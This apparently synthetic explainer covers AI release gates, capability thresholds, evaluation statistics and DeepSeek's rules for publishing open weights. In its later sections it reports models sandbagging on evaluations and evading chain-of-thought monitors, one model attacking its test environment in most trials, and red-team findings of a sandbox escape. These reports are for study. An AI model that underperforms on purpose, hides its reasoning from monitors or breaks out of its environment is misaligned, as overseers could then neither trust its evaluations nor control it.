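# Capability Gates on AI Model Release: Open Weights, Restricted Access, and the Role of Rival Labs and Government Testers

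## What a release gate is and why open weights are a separate decision

A release gate is the procedure an AI developer uses to decide who may have a new model and in what form. The developer compares the model's dangerous abilities with a stated level, called a capability threshold. Developers worry most about models that can break into computer systems or help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. If a model is below the threshold, the developer releases it on its ordinary terms, which for some companies means publishing it for anyone to download. Above the threshold, stricter rules apply, and the developer may give access only to selected users, government testing bodies and occasionally a rival company.

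The access a developer can offer depends on where it keeps the model's weights. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. For practical purposes they are the model, because anyone with the file, suitable hardware and some ordinary software can run it, and with more work can retrain it to behave differently. Most users have hosted access, which means they use the model without receiving the weights. They type into a website, or their own software sends a request through a programming interface (an API), and the developer's servers send back only the answer.

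In an open-weight release, the developer puts the file itself online. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. The licence allowed commercial use and modification, and Inc. Russia pointed out that cloud companies could therefore sell access to R1 independently of DeepSeek. People often call such models "open source", but the term is loose because developers usually keep the training data and much of the training code private.

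### The forms of release, from most to least reversible

A developer can keep a model for internal use, post its weights on the public internet, or choose one of several arrangements in between. The table orders these arrangements by how much the developer can still take back.

| Form of release | What the developer can monitor | What it can patch | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use by staff and automated systems, if it keeps logs | Everything, at will | The whole model, at once |
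| Government testers | Requests, if the tests run on its servers; very little if the testers hold a copy | The hosted version; a separate copy needs replacing | Hosted access at once; for a copy, it relies on the testers to delete it |
| Trusted partners | Requests from a short list of known organisations | The hosted model and its filters | Access, partner by partner |
| Vetted customers | Requests tied to checked identities | The hosted model and its filters | Access, customer by customer |
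| General hosted access | Traffic in bulk, mostly through automated filters; some accounts are false | The hosted model and its filters, for everyone at once | The whole service, at a commercial cost |
| Published weights | Only use of its own hosted service | Nothing in copies already downloaded; it can offer a new version | Nothing that others have already downloaded |

Internal use is less safe than its place at the top suggests. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) issued guidance on AI agents that break their operators' rules during training or testing. Agents are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agencies flagged the copying of model weights as a channel of particular concern, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If an agent or a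 thief gets a copy out, the developer loses much of what it would lose by choosing to publish the weights.

Government testers are few, but they may need a more dangerous version than the public gets, because when a filter blocks a question, testers can't see whether the model could have answered it. Trusted partners are organisations that get a restricted model early, usually to repair their own systems or infrastructure that others rely on. Vetted customers are a larger group whose identity or line of work the developer has checked. For general hosted access, the developer mostly drops that check and relies on service-level safeguards, which are the filters and monitoring that run on its servers.

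In all of these cases, withdrawing access affects only future use. A developer that closes an account cannot take back knowledge of a software flaw the model has already found for that user, or the thousands of answers a competitor has already collected to train its own model. Hosted access is reversible in the sense that the developer can prevent further misuse.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that misuse takes place where nobody is monitoring. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but the developer can legally enforce it only against people it can identify, and people can download a file without identifying themselves.

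### Why the weights need a decision of their own

Three things can stop a malicious user from getting a harmful result from a model: the model may lack the ability, its developer may have trained it to refuse, or a filter on the server may block the request or the reply. Someone using the hosted service faces all three, but someone who has downloaded the weights avoids the filter and can often train the refusals away with modest effort. Then only the model's lack of ability remains as a barrier, and further training may reduce that too.

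A test of the hosted product can therefore give the right answer about hosted access and the wrong one about releasing the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) makes this point in its report on DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, under which approval to offer a model on the website or through the API does not by itself authorise publishing the files.

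If a model is safe enough to publish, even with its refusals removed and no filter in front of it, the developer can usually offer it safely as a service too. This inference is much more reliable than assuming that a model safe to host is also safe to publish. There is a small exception, because a hosted service reaches people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves.

A cautious developer might use a single gate set at the level that publication demands, but this would hold back models that it could have safely offered on its own servers, with filters and monitoring. A single gate set at the level for hosted models would allow dangerous weights to be published. Keeping all weights private also has drawbacks. Firms with confidential data want to run models on their own machines, as Inc. Russia observes, and DeepSeek acknowledges the value of open weights for research,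 competition and independent safety checks. Deciding separately on hosting and publication lets a developer keep some of these benefits where the risk is low.

### How the practice developed

OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, carried out the first well-known staged release in 2019. On 14 February it announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text a user gives it, in four sizes. It published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (here, the same as weights; OpenAI first gave the number as 117 million). It held back the rest because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. It released the version with 355 million parameters in May, the one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with outside researchers who studied misuse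 and ways of detecting machine-written text. By November, OpenAI had reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse, and two researchers from Brown University had published a replica of the largest model.

OpenAI staged the release by model size. Each stage was an open-weight release that could not be undone, so OpenAI could control only how long it waited before the next one. It had also named no threshold, so outsiders could not know in February what finding would justify publication in November. Later gated releases mostly keep the model the same and expand access to it in stages.

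OpenAI changed course with its next model, GPT-3, which it offered in June 2020 only through an API. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named and made the case for this kind of arrangement, in which a developer lets people interact with a model without giving them the software. Shevlane says the developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying or reverse engineering it to get round the restrictions. He argues that cloud services are better suited to both tasks than software on the user's own hardware. Software can then be a tool that people use without possessing it, as well as information that a developer shares or keeps secret.

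Structured access describes how to restrict a model, but not when a developer should do so. If-then commitments address that question. A developer promises in advance that *if* a model shows a certain dangerous ability, *then* certain protections must be in place, and that it will delay release (or even further development) until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), gives the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that consumers couldn't easily get that help from it. Anthropic had already published a policy of this type in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These commitments are attractive because a company can make them without agreeing that its models are dangerous today. Their weakness is that the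 company usually also judges whether the condition has been met.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia turned the idea into a common pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protections, explain how it would stay below them, and publish the resulting framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. If a company could not keep the risk below its threshold, it promised not to develop or deploy the model. The pledge was voluntary, each company set its own thresholds, and DeepSeek did not sign. By January 2025, DeepSeek had an open reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1 across a range of benchmarks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

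Three institutions founded around 2023 often come up in accounts of release gates. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models, sometimes before release. Its American counterpart, a centre within NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for national security risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in July 2023, lets rival developers exchange safety research and warnings.

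The American centre has had three names, which makes the documents confusing. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST records. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main role stayed more or less the same. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently within two weeks, since CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, of 12 October, already uses the new name. The US Department of Commerce's mission statement for CAISI and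 the one on NIST's CAISSI page open in almost the same words, with "SI" replacing "AI" in the later one.

### A generic gate in six steps

There is no single agreed protocol for release. Current practice combines companies' own policies, voluntary arrangements with governments, and some law, chiefly in the European Union and a few American states. One voluntary arrangement is the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August, two months after Executive Order 14409. Even Bengio and colleagues, whose panel represents many countries, endorse no particular regulatory approach. Anyone who wants to compare companies has to build a scale, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does with a panel of independent reviewers.

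The outline below is therefore a composite. Companies merge some steps and repeat others, and outside testers often arrive earlier than step four.

1. The developer tests the model. Its safety staff, sometimes with contractors, set tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre, shows what such a test can look like. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends, and Scale keeps them private so that no model can learn them in training. Scale ran about 30 models on it, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Even when models recognised that a question might be dangerous they mostly answered it. The two results bear on different decisions: accuracy matters for any release, while a developer can do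 something about willingness on its own servers. Testing leaves a record of scores and transcripts, most of which stay inside the company.

2. Safety staff or an internal risk committee compare the results with the threshold. This sounds mechanical and seldom is. Companies tend to write thresholds in words ("significant help to a novice", say) and tests yield numbers, so somebody has to judge whether the one amounts to the other. The committee should leave a written finding, with reasons, for each area of risk.

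3. Managers responsible for safety, security and the product propose a form of release, along with the safeguards that go with it. Their record is a release plan. A developer that may publish the weights needs two such plans, since the safeguards in the first will not be there in the second.

4. Outside testers examine the model. They may be a government body, a specialist firm or, more rarely, a rival developer. The US centre leads unclassified evaluations and concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page sets out. The testers report to the developer and perhaps to their own government. The public may see nothing: by November 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and members of Congress had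 begun to ask why.

5. Senior executives decide, in some companies with a committee or the board. Under voluntary arrangements the outside testers advise and have no veto. The October guidance from NIST and its partner agencies puts the responsibility in the same place, and recommends that an organisation start or resume training, testing or deployment only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk. Inside the company the record is a signed decision. For everyone else it is usually a system card, a document in which the developer summarises the tests and safeguards when it releases the model.

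6. The developer widens access or holds it where it is. Its staff study how the first users behave, partners report what they have found and repaired, and engineers adjust the filters. If access widens, the developer may issue a revised system card or new terms of use. If it holds, there may be no public record at all, and an outsider will find it hard to tell a deliberate hold from a slow product launch. For published weights this step does not exist, because everyone already has the model. A developer that wants evidence from wide use before it decides on the weights has to run the model as a hosted service first.

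## How capability thresholds are set and measured

In the second step of the gate, safety staff compare test results with a threshold. How hard this is depends on how the developer wrote the threshold. An absolute threshold describes a harmful ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and staff judge whether the model has it. With a relative threshold, staff compare the model with others that people can already use. A compute-based threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used in training, because models trained with more operations tend to be more capable.

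### Absolute thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, compares 12 company policies and lists capability thresholds in nine of them. Most companies describe the dangerous ability in words, but xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Anthropic's current levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which covers known weapons, and CB-2, which covers new ones. They replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, which also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

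| Level | What the model can do | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
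| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Develop "functional zero-day exploits" for many hardened critical systems unaided, or plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Protections against misuse and against theft of the weights |
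| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help capable, expert-backed teams to make new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Protections that have to hold against such teams as well as novices |

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. "Counterfactual" help is help beyond what the person could have got anyway. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were today's tools, each powerful model that anyone released would make the next one look less dangerous. With the 2021 baseline, a model's help counts in full even if rival models give the same help.

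Anthropic first applied its protections for the lower level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), they include defences against theft of the weights and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals on almost any subject.

The High and Critical levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* differ mainly in when safeguards are required. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, while a Critical model needs safeguards even if it is never released outside the company. When OpenAI adopted this version in 2025, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it did not yet specify how the company would respond to a Critical model.

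OpenAI had to specify its safeguards in August 2026, when it suspected that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it moved testing into isolated environments, strengthened the encryption of the weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. It also began to monitor all use of Astra as an agent. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

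### Relative thresholds

A relative threshold takes less work to apply. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives the example of a new model that scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one its developer has already judged safe to release. The developer can then infer that the new model is acceptable too, without running a long series of expert tests. DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights also uses relative tiers.

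Whether a new model can be judged safe because it is weaker than an older one depends on why the older model was safe. If the older model lacked the dangerous ability, a weaker model will usually be safe however it is released. The Frontier Model Forum also allows a comparison with a model that is safe only because of its safeguards, provided the developer applies similar safeguards to the new one. That comparison can justify hosted access, but not publishing the weights.

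Relative thresholds can also drift. Suppose a developer lets each new model score 5% higher than the last without further checks. After ten releases, scores could have risen by about 63%, although no single comparison looked alarming. Fixing the reference point prevents this. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies some way behind the leaders, sets its cut-offs well below the scores of named models from 2024 and of human experts. On one test of laboratory protocols, the experts scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.1%; the template leaves a blank for the company to fill in its own, lower limit. A model that exceeds any of the limits goes on to more thorough tests.

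### Compute and perplexity as proxies

Compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text the model learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Some laws use a compute figure like this to define which models they cover.

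The number of operations used to train a model works well as a trigger for testing but can't replace it, because it only indirectly measures what the model can do. Better algorithms produce the same ability from fewer operations, and extra training on a narrow subject can add a dangerous skill with few additional operations. METR partly corrects for this by using effective compute, which counts improvements in efficiency as if they were additional operations. If a developer doubles its operations and also makes each one twice as productive, its effective compute rises fourfold, and the template requires it to repeat the full evaluation.

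In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by another general proxy, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. To calculate it, one averages −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next, and raises *e* to that average. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

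PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2. OpenAI proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can monitor their models better. Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

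One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects gains in efficiency. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a METR staff member, speaking in a personal capacity, who thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. However, perplexity captures only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. thezvi points out that OpenAI's own graph showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they were released almost three years apart and the later model could reason through long problems. A release gate based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly the same model.

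Pachocki concedes this point and three others, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Developers measure perplexity on different texts, so their scores aren't comparable. A given perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so a small improvement near that floor may reflect a large gain in ability.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model must also become sufficiently more accurate to get a better perplexity score, but perplexity can still rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. For example, two models might answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55% on nine questions and 45% on the tenth, so it gets nine right. The second gives the right answer a probability of 90% on seven questions and 45% on the other three, so it gets seven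 right. The second model still has the better (lower) perplexity, about 1.4 against 1.9, because it is much more confident on the questions it gets right.

### How developers test for a dangerous ability

Developers can't directly test most of the real-world outcomes that absolute thresholds describe, so they use substitutes. These range from easy tests that give weak evidence to laborious ones that give stronger evidence. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, are among the easiest. A computer can mark one in hours, so developers can repeat it on every version of a model. But most benchmarks test knowledge or short exercises. A model may be able to answer questions about laboratory work but not to guide a beginner whose experiment has failed.

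A bottleneck assessment makes better use of such tests. Experts first identify a step that stops most would-be attackers, such as hands-on laboratory work, and the developer tests whether the model can get a novice past it. If the step is necessary and the model can't get a novice past it, the model can't make the whole attack possible for a novice. If the model succeeds, other obstacles may still stop the novice, so the method can rule out this risk more reliably than it can confirm it.

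Testing for a bottleneck capability clears models wrongly when experts have chosen the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats but may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that would each fail alone, using one for ideas and the other for practical detail.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and look for what the model lets them do. This can uncover abilities that no one wrote a test question for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests of Astra against a hardened web browser and operating system. The model found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack. Once the browser had opened a single file, the attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. This result is close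 to what the Critical threshold describes, so it is stronger evidence than a benchmark score. But red-teaming results depend on who the experts are and how long they have, which makes them hard to compare across companies.

The most realistic tests simulate a large part of an attack. For cybersecurity, testers build a range, a network of computers used only for models to attack. The UK AI Security Institute has one that imitates a company's network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10. The range had no active defenders, so these results show that the model can complete a long attack, but not whether it could do so while a security team was trying to stop it.

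For biology, the equivalent is a human uplift trial, in which researchers give some people access to a model and compare their results with those of people without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for tasks that together represented the work of recreating a virus. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

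The researchers detected no benefit from the models, but this is far from proof that there was none. A 95% interval calculated from the published percentages runs from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. A 7-point improvement would roughly double the internet group's success rate. To detect a doubling from 6% to 12% reliably, the researchers would have needed about 350 people in each group. The novices with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the researchers estimated a 1.4-fold improvement across the pooled tasks, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

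The trial used models from mid-2025, which newer models have since surpassed. It is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores at that time did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but developers can't use it to clear a late-2026 model for release.

### What ten attempts can establish

Results from the cyber range are also statistically uncertain. Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but a model with a rather different true rate could easily get the same result by luck. The table gives the true rates consistent with various results at 95% confidence, assuming that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

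| Result | Observed rate | True rates consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | up to 26% |
| 0 of 59 | 0% | up to 5% |
| 0 of 299 | 0% | up to 1% |

The first two intervals overlap a lot. If the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time, given nine successes in twenty attempts. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these twenty attempts don't show that it is.

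Scores of zero matter most for a release gate, because developers usually want to show that a model *cannot* do something. If the true success rate is *r*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *r*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 26%, so a model that succeeds in one attempt out of four could still fail all ten. To rule out a success rate of 5% by the same standard, the developer needs 59 failures in a row, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

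A 5% success rate also understates the risk, because attackers can try again. With 20 independent attempts, a model with that rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider of a hosted service may notice repeated attempts, but someone running downloaded weights can keep trying as often as their hardware allows.

Sampling uncertainty affects any claimed safety margin. Suppose a developer draws its red line at a 50% completion rate, and its model finishes 3 of 10 attempts. The developer might claim a margin of 20 percentage points, but the confidence interval extends to 65%, so there may be no margin at all. Measuring from the upper end of the interval would be more honest. To show a 20-point margin that way, the developer would have to run more attempts or find a much weaker model.

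More attempts reduce only sampling error. A thousand runs would give a precise success rate for this simulated network, with these tools and this amount of computing time, but wouldn't show how the model performs on other networks. The interval around that rate also doesn't account for the possibility that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability.

### Why a low score may understate the danger

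Elicitation is developers' term for getting a model to show its full ability. Methods include better prompts, access to software tools, more time to reason, and programs that let several copies of the model divide a task. These can change a score dramatically. Newman and colleagues cite a test of finding software vulnerabilities in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent. A developer that had tested only the single agent would have badly underestimated what a user could do.

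Refusals can also produce low scores, so some developers test a version of the model that refuses less often. METR's template goes further and asks the developer to show that a task is "robustly *not* doable" even after the efforts a malicious person with the full weights might make, including retraining the model for the harmful task. A developer that plans to publish the weights needs this kind of test.

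Even careful elicitation results go out of date, because users discover better prompts and build better tools after a release. A model that failed at a task in the laboratory may succeed six months later with the same weights. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving room for such improvements or giving each result an expiry date, and METR's template calls for repeating the full evaluation at least every six months. If the weights have already been published, a bad result on a later test comes too late for the developer to withdraw them.

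Strong models can also reach the top score on a test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the hardest question requires, so the test can no longer rank Astra against a stronger model. The answers may also have been in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI then built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. The new test removes much of the concern about contamination, but each of its 20 items is worth five percentage points.

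A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models could tell test transcripts from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Both the figure and the model are now old, and a model that can tell the difference may not act on it.

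The more serious possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch of GPT-6 Astra, reports that in adversarial tests Astra could do this without the company's monitors detecting it. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there. OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so the result does not show that it tends to hide its ability.

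Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, doesn't undermine the finding that Astra is above the threshold, because a model can't fake a working exploit. But a finding that a later model is below a threshold will be open to doubt if the main evidence is a low score. Training the model directly on the task makes it harder to hide an ability, and a low score deserves suspicion if it is out of line with the model's general competence.

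Tests of behaviour have the opposite weakness, because a model that recognises the test can behave well during it. OpenAI placed models in a simulated hacking exercise with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding system instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The count of attempts alone doesn't show whether Astra respects limits better, as OpenAI concludes, or is better at recognising a test.

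### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

Because there are many reasons to distrust a low score, a developer sometimes can't tell which side of the threshold a model is on. On 6 August 2026, preliminary evaluations of OpenAI's Astra gave strong enough results that the company applied its stricter controls at once. It announced the next day that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited until then to apply the controls, it would have spent over three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker ones.

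Anthropic had reasoned the same way in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 the protections required for models past the lower weapons threshold, though it had not established that the model was past it.

The argument for this kind of precaution is that a developer that wrongly treats a model as safe may help someone carry out a serious attack, while one that wrongly treats it as dangerous only loses time, money and some legitimate users. The argument is even stronger when the developer plans to publish the weights.

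The objection is that "cannot rule out" makes the threshold too flexible. The written threshold concerns what a model can do, but the decision now depends on how confident the company is, which depends partly on how thoroughly it has tested. A company that has run few tests could conclude either that it can rule out nothing or that it has seen no evidence of danger. It might apply the cautious reading to one model and require firm proof of danger for the next, commercially important one, and outsiders would struggle to show that it had broken its own rule.

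Not all companies consider this flexibility a fault. Microsoft, in its policy as quoted by METR, defends qualitative thresholds because they allow for differences between models and for a science that is still young. OpenAI accepts in *People must remain in control of the future* that even shared industry standards will need some judgement to interpret. Even a strict threshold doesn't cover a danger that nobody has identified. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific threats that are plausible and measurable in advance.

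Newman and colleagues object mainly to who makes the judgement. When Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for cyber attacks, they welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them. The US government now has its own threshold for cyber capability, but it is classified.

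A developer can remain cautious and leave itself much less room to interpret test results if it commits to score thresholds before seeing the results. Under METR's template, a company would publish early warning scores, below which it is confident that a model lacks the dangerous ability, and the scores it would expect from a model that has the ability. If a model scored between the two, the company would have to treat it as dangerous. The company could also state how many attempts and how much elicitation it needs before concluding that a model is below the early warning scores, so that ten failures on a simulated network would not count as proof.

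## How a developer decides whether weights may be published

Because developers can't take back published weights, a few have written separate rules for releasing them. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind R1, published its rules on 3 December 2026 in a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risks, its term for the large-scale harm that highly capable models could cause. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) repeats a description of the document as China's first policy of this kind designed for open weights.

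Chinese developers rarely published this kind of reasoning. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for severe risks, but Chinese companies did not announce such results. A year later, the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 3.6%, or about 31, came with published safety tests, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026).

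### DeepSeek's risk areas and tiers

DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The first two also appear in most American policies. Harmful manipulation includes large-scale persuasion and deception, and loss of control includes a model copying itself to other machines or improving itself.

In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API, and places it in one of three tiers based on these comparisons. The table combines ChinaTechNews' account with the wording in IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

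| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Follow standard procedures |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the risk against its red lines, reduce it, test without guardrails, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
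| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Show and record a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

The tier depends on the risk area because an overall ranking can hide a dangerous ability in one area. DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813, released in August 2026, had weak results on general benchmarks but was good at finding security vulnerabilities, as it-daily.net reported in *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. An overall score would have understated its cyber risk.

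A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek says a released model must stay below. DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In the first version of that framework, analysts considered where a model runs, who might misuse it and which of its abilities a misuser would need. Publishing the weights changes where the model can run and who might misuse it, even if its abilities stay the same.

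DeepSeek has to estimate the risk that remains after its protections are in place. Exame explains the safety margin as the gap between this risk and the level the company considers unacceptable. For published weights, the estimate should count only protections that still work after someone has downloaded the model.

The policy doesn't specify how large the margin must be. According to Actualno, DeepSeek bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement about advanced AI safety and on an international discussion that is still developing. ChinaTechNews adds that the policy has no fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek can therefore consider dangers that a benchmark would miss, but two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same test results show a sufficient margin.

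### Who approves publication

The DeepSeek AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which has at least seven members, must approve any release of weights in L2 or L3. Its members can consider the benefits of release as well as the risks. Open weights let security staff run models on their own machines to find flaws, and let outside programmers use them to build safety tools. The policy also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of the teams that manage releases, which should make it harder for a launch date to influence a test result.

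Inc. Russia describes DeepSeek's committee as internal. However, China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review in science and technology require such committees to have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation. If the committee follows those measures, a few outsiders take part in the decision, but DeepSeek appoints them.

The reported provisions give government agencies, independent testers and rival developers no vote on whether weights are published, and no right to see the safety margin analysis that DeepSeek documents internally. ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models.

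Outsiders will get a shorter account in the model card, the document that accompanies a model's files. For each future release, the card must describe the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing. Readers will be able to see that DeepSeek claims to have applied the gate, but not how close the model came to a red line or whether anyone on the committee objected.

### A worked example

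Suppose a developer using DeepSeek's rules scores a new model's dangerous ability in each area from 0 to 100. The numbers below are invented, and real assessments rely more on judgement.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry and biology | 42 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 45 | 50 | 65 | L1 |
| Cyberattacks | 63 | 55 | 75 | L2 |
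| Loss of control | 60 | 40 | 60 | L3 |
| Average | 52.5 | 48.75 | 67.5 | (not used) |

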